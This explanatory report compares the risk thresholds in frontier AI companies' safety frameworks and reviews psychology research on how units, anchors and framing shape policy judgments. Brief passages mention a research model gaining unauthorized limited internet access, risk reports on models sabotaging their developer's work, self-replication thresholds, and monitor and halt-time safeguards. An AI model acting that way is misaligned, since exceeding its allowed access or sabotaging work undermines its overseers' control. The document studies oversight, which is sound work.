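| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles in speed | "Catastrophic"; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
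| OpenAI | High: helps novices make known weapons. Critical: helps experts create new ones, or makes a weapon without human help | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; or automates any of its AI research teams at similar cost | "Severe"; no figure |

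All three companies define biological risk in terms of uplift, but with different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline for new weapons.

The companies watch how much AI speeds up AI research because a model that accelerates its own field could bring every other danger sooner. Suppose a year's normal progress took only four months. That threefold speed-up would pass Anthropic's limit if AI was a plausible cause, but it would fall short of OpenAI's fivefold limit. Google DeepMind's limit is a "substantial" speed-up, so the company would have to judge whether this one qualified.

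OpenAI's dollar threshold for severe harm is more than a hundred times the one in California's law. Google DeepMind refers to "expected harm", which normally means a probability multiplied by a loss, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths counts as 100 deaths. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm, so an outsider can't tell whether that would count as severe.

A few frameworks have used test scores as limits. In 2024 Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised to start full testing for dangerous capabilities once a model scored above 50 percent on a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed release only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Limits like these are easy to check but don't guarantee safety. A model that answered 4 percent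 of requests for help with weapons would meet xAI's limit on restricted queries, yet a persistent user might get an answer after about 25 tries.

### From wording to decision

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show that a test can measure something quite different from what the threshold describes. The threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, but the uplift trial counted errors in biologists' written procedures. The policy doesn't say how many errors would put a model over the threshold, so Anthropic's staff had to judge what the result meant for less skilled people doing physical work. They were unsure whether Mythos Preview was over the threshold, but treated Mythos 5 as over it.

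That decision mattered less because Anthropic had been using the corresponding safeguards since 2025. The threshold for new weapons may matter more, and it is even harder to test. Anthropic describes a model that could help a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs as much as recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists would. No exam can show this, so the company asks experts for their opinions, as it did with the 0-to-4 ratings for Mythos 5.1.

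Anthropic had a different problem with its test of AI research ability in February 2026. Its policy then had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, according to its system card, the document that reports its safety tests. In one test, it sped up a program 427-fold. Anthropic had set a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work.

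Anthropic still decided that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the job well, and the automated tests covered only part of it, but a survey of 16 people at the company selling the model is a weak basis for such an important decision. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

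Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research, only the much higher one for replacing the whole research staff or doubling the speed of progress. A separate category for models that could sabotage important work covers some of the same danger. Even so, Anthropic removed the lower threshold just as it was becoming hard to say its models fell below it. The company concedes it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds.

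### When OpenAI couldn't rule it out

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August over Astra, which was then unreleased. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

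OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules before it was sure whether its Astra model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new rules, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1 it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later, with stronger protections against cyber misuse.

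OpenAI released Astra 27 days after deciding, on August 7, that the model might be Critical. The threshold changed how OpenAI built and guarded the model but didn't keep it off the market for long. Under the company's original 2023 rules, it could have released Astra only if safeguards had reduced the model's rating to "medium". The 2025 version removed that limit. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would release "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar.

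The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the sections on safeguards generally didn't say how sure the company had to be that they worked, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment". With Astra, this became the main question, because everyone could agree that the model had crossed the threshold and still disagree about whether its safeguards were good enough.

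OpenAI's reason for revising the framework is that dangers now arise during training as well as after release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those engineers write for nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had introduced such safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

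Many of the numbers in these newer documents describe the safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, and it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It can measure these times more precisely than the harm a model might cause. They show how quickly the company could respond to a problem, but a fast response depends on the monitors detecting the problem. OpenAI's second pause of the year, from September 20 to October 1, followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, and no capability test had triggered the pause.

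### From effective compute to a research staff

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, used effective compute to decide when to test. This measure counts better methods as well as extra operations, so a run with three times the operations and methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. The policy called for tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

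At the rates described earlier, compute grows fivefold a year and the compute needed halves every eight months. Effective compute therefore grows about 14-fold a year, which would be a fourfold increase roughly every six months.

The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that a model that barely passed as safe would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. If the next test came after a fourfold increase, the remaining buffer would be a factor of 1.5, or less than two months of growth.

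The buffer proved impossible to calculate with confidence. In its first-year review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that one round of testing had finished three days late. The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month interval to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for better tests. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed. The trigger for that analysis is therefore a comparison between named models.

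Anthropic also changed which ability it was concerned about. In 2023 it watched for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In 2024 it decided that the level it had set for this ability didn't require stronger safeguards, and made that level a checkpoint for further tests. That year it also reported using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It used an entry-level researcher as the yardstick in 2025 and the whole research staff in 2026.

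The definition of doubled progress needed several corrections. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that "double" meant two years of AI progress in one, not twice the productivity of researchers. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, doubled progress is 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

In a further revision in July, Anthropic specified that progress has to speed up in absolute terms. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast, but a chip shortage makes it half as fast. Progress continues at the old rate, so this part of the threshold isn't met, even though researchers may depend heavily on AI. Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and it reasons that steady progress isn't runaway. But if the shortage ends, the rate of progress could double soon afterward, leaving little time to prepare.

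### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise to pause remained in the policy until February 2026.

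The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

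Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Another is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The company also says it may pause at any other time.

Critics see the change as a retreat. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety in November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is reasonable, but the remaining promises may rarely apply. Leading developers are often only months apart, so a company will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Employees and outsiders could also hold the company to a promise to pause, which they can't do if the policy only permits a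 pause.

The other two companies also take rivals into account. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. The baseline for a release decision can therefore change as other models do, whereas the threshold is always measured against a world without generative AI. If a model reaches an alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, but the company thinks the real threshold is still distant, it may raise the alert threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, considers it an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

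### Europe's risk tiers

The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to divide each major risk into *tiers*. They must define the tiers at least partly by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that their models haven't reached. They must also explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable, and include a safety margin. Each company chooses its own tiers, so tier 2 at one developer may be equivalent to tier 3 at another.

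The requirement has widened what companies track. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025 and said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service. But its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, has tiers for all four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

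Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. The forecasts are meant to give developers time to build safeguards before a model exceeds that tier.

Suppose a company's next tier for hacking starts at 70 percent on some test, its best model scores 40 percent, and scores rise by 10 points every four months. The company would forecast reaching the tier in a year. But Mythos Preview appeared to bring more than eight months of progress in two. If progress on the hacking test sped up as much, the company would reach the tier in three months. It should therefore forecast a range of 3 to 12 months instead of a single date, and plan for the early end.

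### Starting from acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or government first decide how much risk is acceptable, then calculate which capabilities would push risk above that level.

For example, it might decide that a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people. If there are A serious attempts a year, the model raises each one's chance of success by u, and safeguards deny its help to a share s of attackers, the added risk is roughly

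R = A × u × (1 − s)

With two attempts a year and no safeguards, the model could raise the chance of success by at most 1 in 20,000. Beyond that limit, the company needs safeguards. Safeguards that stop 99 percent of attackers would raise the limit to 1 in 200, beyond which even those safeguards are too weak. Analysts would then look for test results that correspond to each limit.

This method makes companies state how effective their safeguards must be, which most frameworks leave vague. It also separates a factual question, how much a model helps attackers, from a value judgment, how much risk the public should bear. Engineers can estimate the first but have no special authority to decide the second.

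Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. By the formula for trial sizes, a trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect a rise of 1 in 20,000, even if nobody succeeded without the model. If there were 20 serious attempts a year instead of two, both limits would be a tenth as high. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues wouldn't rely on the calculation to approve individual models.

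Developers seldom state a probability, for similar reasons. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings surprises. Developers are probably also concerned about publicity and lawsuits. After the headlines about 50 casualties, few companies would want to announce that they accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing thousands of people.

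A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it publishes a figure. Anthropic said in February that its new risk reports would "quantify risk", but it described the chance of Mythos Preview taking destructive actions on its own only as very low. That could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and a government should respond very differently to each.

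## How does the choice of unit change people's judgment?

When a company calls a risk "very low", readers have to decide for themselves what probability that means. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write in a report that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

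The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a chance above 90 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that readers gave figures closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, and that their answers varied with their views on climate change. If readers also interpret "very low" as closer to 50 percent than intended, some will think an AI company is admitting to a larger risk than it meant. This matters most for claims about damage thresholds.

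Psychologists have mostly studied these effects with diseases, cars and prison sentences, so we can only guess how far the results apply to the five AI yardsticks.

### Anchors

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the gap. The article gives no sample size, but later researchers have repeated this kind of experiment many times.

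*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants estimated quantities such as the population of Chicago after reading a number that was clearly too high or too low. On all four questions, in all 36 samples, people who read the high number gave larger estimates on average than those who read the low one. The size of this anchoring effect ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, measured as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 1.17 means that the average person who saw the high number gave a larger estimate than about 88 percent of those who saw the low one.

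Random numbers seem to be weak anchors, so the wheel is a misleading example in one respect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8, even after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random or measured something different from what people had to estimate. In another experiment, 316 people rolled a die to generate a price for a bottle of wine, and the price didn't change how much money they wanted for it.

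*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, also found weaker anchoring when the number was less informative about the right answer. The meta-analysis suggests that financial incentives reduce anchoring, but the metastudy found little or no effect, matching the 1974 result.

Legislators may reasonably assume that someone had a reason for choosing the figures in a statute, such as 10²⁶ operations or 50 casualties. Those figures could therefore influence later compute and damage thresholds more than a random number from a wheel would. The same evidence suggests that a FLOP figure would affect estimates in deaths or dollars much less.

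A question can also contain an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, people named a value they thought had only a 1-in-10 chance of being too high, or of being too low. A second group saw the median answers and judged the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's answers, but the second group's median was 3 to 1, which implies a 25 percent chance instead of 10 percent. The first group was overconfident, since the events it gave a 1-in-10 chance happened 24 percent of the time.

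Damage forecasts may also depend on how the question is asked. Experts' answers might imply a higher probability of large losses when a regulator asks for the chance that an attack causes a loss above $1 billion than when it asks for the loss that only one attack in ten would exceed.

Tversky and Kahneman also use anchoring to explain mistakes about chains of events. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most chose the second bet, although its chance is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Most also preferred the single draw from the half-red bag to drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance. People seem to start from the odds of a single draw and adjust too little.

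Someone reading an uplift report might overestimate the chance that one attacker completes every step of an attack, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many attackers succeeds.

### Lives saved and lives lost

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes the classic framing experiment. Participants chose between two programs to combat a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

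The programs are the same in both versions, but 72 percent of the first group chose the certain outcome and only 22 percent of the second group did (Joe and Leif, *Exactly*, 2013). Prospect theory, the leading explanation, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life changes their feelings less than the one before.

Suppose the value people place on lives rises with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200, or 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so the certain program looks better. For losses, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

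The effect is real but smaller than the original study found. Klein and colleagues found a d of 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and the difference was statistically significant in 31 of 36 samples. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, lists four more attempts, all successful. For moral judgments generally, McDonald (2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average d of 0.50 when different people saw different versions. There was some sign that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished.

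Critics have argued that the two versions don't mean quite the same thing. David Mandel suggested that the effect came from imprecise language, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Joe and Leif repeated the experiment with more exact wording and still found the effect.

A second objection is that the certain option mentions only the survivors in one version and only the dead in the other. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compared 81 variants and found that this explained part of the effect. A follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, tested 1,697 people. The 477 who read full descriptions of both the good and the bad outcomes still showed a framing effect.

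*A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) separates *equivalency framing*, where two descriptions have the same logical content, from *emphasis framing*, where each highlights a different aspect of an issue. These experiments use equivalency framing, while the choice among the five AI yardsticks is a matter of emphasis framing. An official who reacts differently to a FLOP count and a virology score therefore isn't necessarily being irrational. The disease problem is a closer match for a damage forecast, which an agency could state as deaths prevented by blocking a model or as deaths caused by releasing it.

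A message can change how people feel without changing their views on policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers showed health messages to 15,929 people in 84 countries. Messages about endangering yourself and others made people more anxious than messages about protecting yourself and others, but didn't improve their attitudes toward the policies.

The choice between "allow" and "forbid" in describing a rule can matter more. In a 1941 American survey, 62 percent of people said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 percent said it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues found a much larger effect in their replication (d = 1.96, compared with 0.65 in the original). A damage threshold might attract more opposition if headline writers describe it as allowing models to kill up to 50 people than if they describe it as blocking models likely to kill more. The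 comparison with the survey is loose, however, because these two descriptions aren't logically equivalent.

### Miles, gallons and months

The US usually states fuel economy in miles per gallon. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a 12-mpg car with a 14-mpg one cuts fuel use from 833 gallons to 714, a saving of 119. Replacing a 28-mpg car with a 40-mpg one cuts it from 357 gallons to 250, a saving of only 107, although the gain in miles per gallon is six times as large.

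Seventy-seven college students ranked five such replacements by their benefit to the environment, with 1 as the best.

| Replacement | Gain in miles per gallon | Gallons saved over 10,000 miles | Correct rank | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 to 50 | 16 | 94 | 3 | 1.18 |
| 18 to 28 | 10 | 198 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 42 to 48 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3.29 |
| 16 to 20 | 4 | 125 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 22 to 24 | 2 | 38 | 4 | 4.86 |

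Sixty percent of the students ranked the cars exactly by gain in miles per gallon, and 1 percent ranked them by fuel saved. In a separate experiment, 171 adults advised a town that wanted to cut its fuel use. The town could replace 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with ones that got 19, or another 100 that got 34 with ones that got 44. The first plan saves 14,035 gallons a year and the second saves 6,684. Twenty-five percent of people who saw only miles per gallon chose the first plan, compared with 64 percent of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

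Speed-up figures, which companies use to describe how much AI helps their researchers, could mislead readers in the same way as miles per gallon, because equal increases in speed save less and less time. Doubling the speed of research fits a year's progress into six months, which saves six months. Going from double to five times the normal speed saves only another 3.6 months, though readers might well assume that the second step saves more.

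Using a smaller unit can also make a difference look bigger. In *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger*, Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011) found that a gap between warranties seemed larger in months (84 and 108) than in years (7 and 9). People focused on the size of the numbers, and the effect disappeared when the researchers reminded them that the unit was arbitrary. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* describes a similar effect in an earlier experiment, in which an anchor of "7,300 m" led to higher estimates than one of "7.3 km".

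With named-model equivalence, a lag of 240 days might sound longer than one of eight months. Scientific notation could make a tenfold difference in training compute look small, because 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ differ by only one digit.

The range of answers on a questionnaire can influence what people report. In one experiment on daily television watching, fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when that was the top category than when the scale continued past four and a half. Klein and colleagues reproduced the effect almost exactly, with a d of 0.49 compared with the original 0.50. An expert who rates a model's uplift from 0 to 4 may likewise be influenced by how the company describes each point on the scale.

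A unit can also remind people of something they care about. *Translated Attributes as Choice Architecture* (Ungemach, Camilleri and colleagues, 2018) described the same fuel economy as miles per gallon, fuel cost and greenhouse gas emissions. Adding these measures made people who cared about the environment more likely to choose the efficient car, although they could have worked out the new figures from the old ones. Similarly, expressing training compute in dollars might make legislators think of start-ups, while expressing it as electricity use might make them think of the power grid.

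People can mistake a translation into another unit for extra evidence. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people are more confident in predictions based on closely related inputs, even though independent inputs would make those predictions more accurate. A legislator who learns a model's compute, training cost and electricity use may feel that she has three separate signs of its power, although the three figures largely measure the same thing.

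### Risk formats

The choice between relative and absolute figures matters in medicine as well as for uplift. Akl and colleagues (2011) compared the two formats in *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions*, a Cochrane review of 35 studies. Readers understood a relative reduction ("halves the risk") and an absolute one about equally well. But they perceived the reduction as larger when it was given in relative terms, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations.

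The review found studies of patients, other members of the public and health professionals, but none of policymakers. If legislators respond as these groups did, an uplift described as "2.5 times" will seem more alarming than the same uplift described as "3 percentage points", even to those who understand both figures.

People also pay too little attention to the second number in a phrase like "10 out of 100". In *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. A 1-in-10,000 chance of passing a damage threshold might therefore look worse when written as 100 in a million.

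Sample size is also easy to neglect. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would have more days in a year when over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Fifty-three said the numbers would be about the same. The small hospital would actually have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because small groups vary more. Someone who makes this mistake with an uplift trial or a human baseline would trust a result from ten participants as much as one from a thousand.

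### Growth that speeds up

Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse order. The correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result enough.

People also misjudge steady percentage growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people growing series of numbers and asked them to continue the pattern. Often, two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

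Readers can easily make this error with AI time horizons. Suppose a model can do eight-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every four months. The first doubling adds eight hours. A reader who expects the same increase every four months would predict 56 hours after two years, but six doublings give 512. Readers can make the same mistake with training compute, which has grown about fivefold a year.

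Charts of AI progress often use a *logarithmic* scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so exponential growth looks like a straight line. In 2020, newspapers used both logarithmic and ordinary linear scales for COVID-19 deaths. For *The Scale of COVID-19 Graphs Affects Understanding, Attitudes, and Policy Preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,000 Americans a graph of deaths on one scale or the other. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84 percent of those who saw the linear graph answered correctly, compared with 41 percent of those who saw the logarithmic one. The groups also differed in how worried they were and which policies they preferred.

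The choice of unit has a less certain effect on policy than on understanding. In a Canadian experiment, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that showing COVID-19 cases on a logarithmic rather than a linear scale did not affect citizens' support for confinement. A logarithmic chart of training compute could therefore leave officials with a poor sense of how fast compute is growing without changing which laws they support.

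### Do experts and politicians do better?

Knowledge of the subject seems to reduce anchoring. In the metastudy, people who said they knew more about a topic were less affected by the number they had seen. That could reflect other differences between people, but *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two experiments, with 567 participants in total, that created expertise by training people on a visual estimation task. The trained group was less susceptible to anchoring than the novices.

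Professional status offers less protection. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an experiment in which judges chose a sentence after reading a prosecutor's demand. Judges who saw a demand for 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who saw a demand for 12, even though the judges knew that a computer science student had played the prosecutor. Statistical training also has limits. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples.

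The difference may be that judges know the law well but have no way to calculate the right number of months. Many AI thresholds have the same problem. An engineer can check a FLOP estimate, but expertise can't determine whether a catastrophe starts at 50 casualties or 100, so experts may be more susceptible to anchoring on damage thresholds than on any other yardstick.

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other citizens. Framing strongly affected the risks they took, and they were more inclined than other citizens to persist with a failing investment and to favor whichever policy was labeled the status quo. If the status quo result carries over to AI policy, a compute threshold that is already law would have an advantage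 over a better one.

In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) found more encouraging results for Dutch members of parliament, who departed from consistent choices in the direction that prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. Few legislators took part, so the safest conclusion from the two studies is that holding office doesn't remove framing effects. Whether it strengthens or weakens them is unclear.

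Officials who prepare policy also show the effect. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff chose differently depending on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and their political views affected how they interpreted data. In a further experiment, discussing a problem with colleagues reduced some of these biases. Most of the other experiments tested people alone, but a legislator will often first see a figure such as 10²⁶ FLOP in a briefing or a committee, where someone else may ask what it means.

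## Do first numbers and familiar comparisons steer AI policy and opinion?

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, two political scientists and an AI think tank sent one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email emphasized either technological competition or ethics, and offered a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

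Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, counted how often people in these offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the background email, and stories raised it by 34 percent. They treat the two as equally effective. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain that offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI responded more.

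Both percentages are relative increases, so a rise from 3 to 4 percent of offices would count as a 33 percent increase. Clicking a link is also very different from voting for a bill. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that legislators pay more attention to technical information than to a good story.

No known experiment has compared people's reactions to the same AI system described in FLOP, relative to experts, as uplift, and in deaths or dollars. The nearest studies varied the proposed regulation or the risk instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to rate regulatory proposals that differed in purpose, in who wrote the rules, and in whether the rules were national or international. Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, a study of European and American policymakers, experts and citizens, randomly assigned 1,310 participants to read about disinformation,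 job loss or online child safety. Reading about disinformation or child safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals', though liberals were more supportive overall.

### Extinction headlines and arrival dates

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

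Critics say these warnings distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. In one experiment, people who read the headlines about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but a larger experiment didn't reproduce the drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results leave open what happens inside institutions. An agency with a fixed budget has to choose which danger to work on, even though a person can worry about both.

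Another experiment came closer to testing a number as an anchor. In a study of 2,440 American adults, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), UC Merced's summary of the study, reports that earlier dates generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three dated groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences didn't differ.

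UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found that date more believable. That would fit the general finding that anchors work better when they seem informative. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away, and people might find an early date more credible now.

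Small changes of wording seem to matter less than content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people seven or eight pages about AI in one of two styles. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to most of the views measured, such as whether AI is good for society.

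Another 97 people became less positive about AI's effect on society, and less confident that testing could make it safe, after reading articles warning of catastrophe. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But if content does matter more than style, choosing among the five yardsticks could have a larger effect than choosing between synonyms, because each yardstick gives people different information about a model.

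### Experts answer the question they get

The largest effects of wording in this field come from surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the fall of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

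An occupation consists of tasks, so a 69-year gap makes little sense if the researchers took both questions literally. But wording may not explain the whole gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made the researchers think of practical obstacles.

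Grace and colleagues also asked about timing in two ways. Half the researchers gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the years by which its probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. For machines that can do every task, the midpoint was 34 years away with fixed periods and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had found a similar effect, with timelines 57 percent shorter when the probabilities were fixed. The periods in the question may have acted as anchors, since a list that runs to 50 years suggests 50 years is a reasonable answer.

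Later progress has made the dates obsolete, but the differences between them still matter for claims of expert parity. A labor ministry that asked researchers about tasks in 2023 would have prepared for a change within a generation, but it might not have prepared at all if it had asked the same researchers about occupations.

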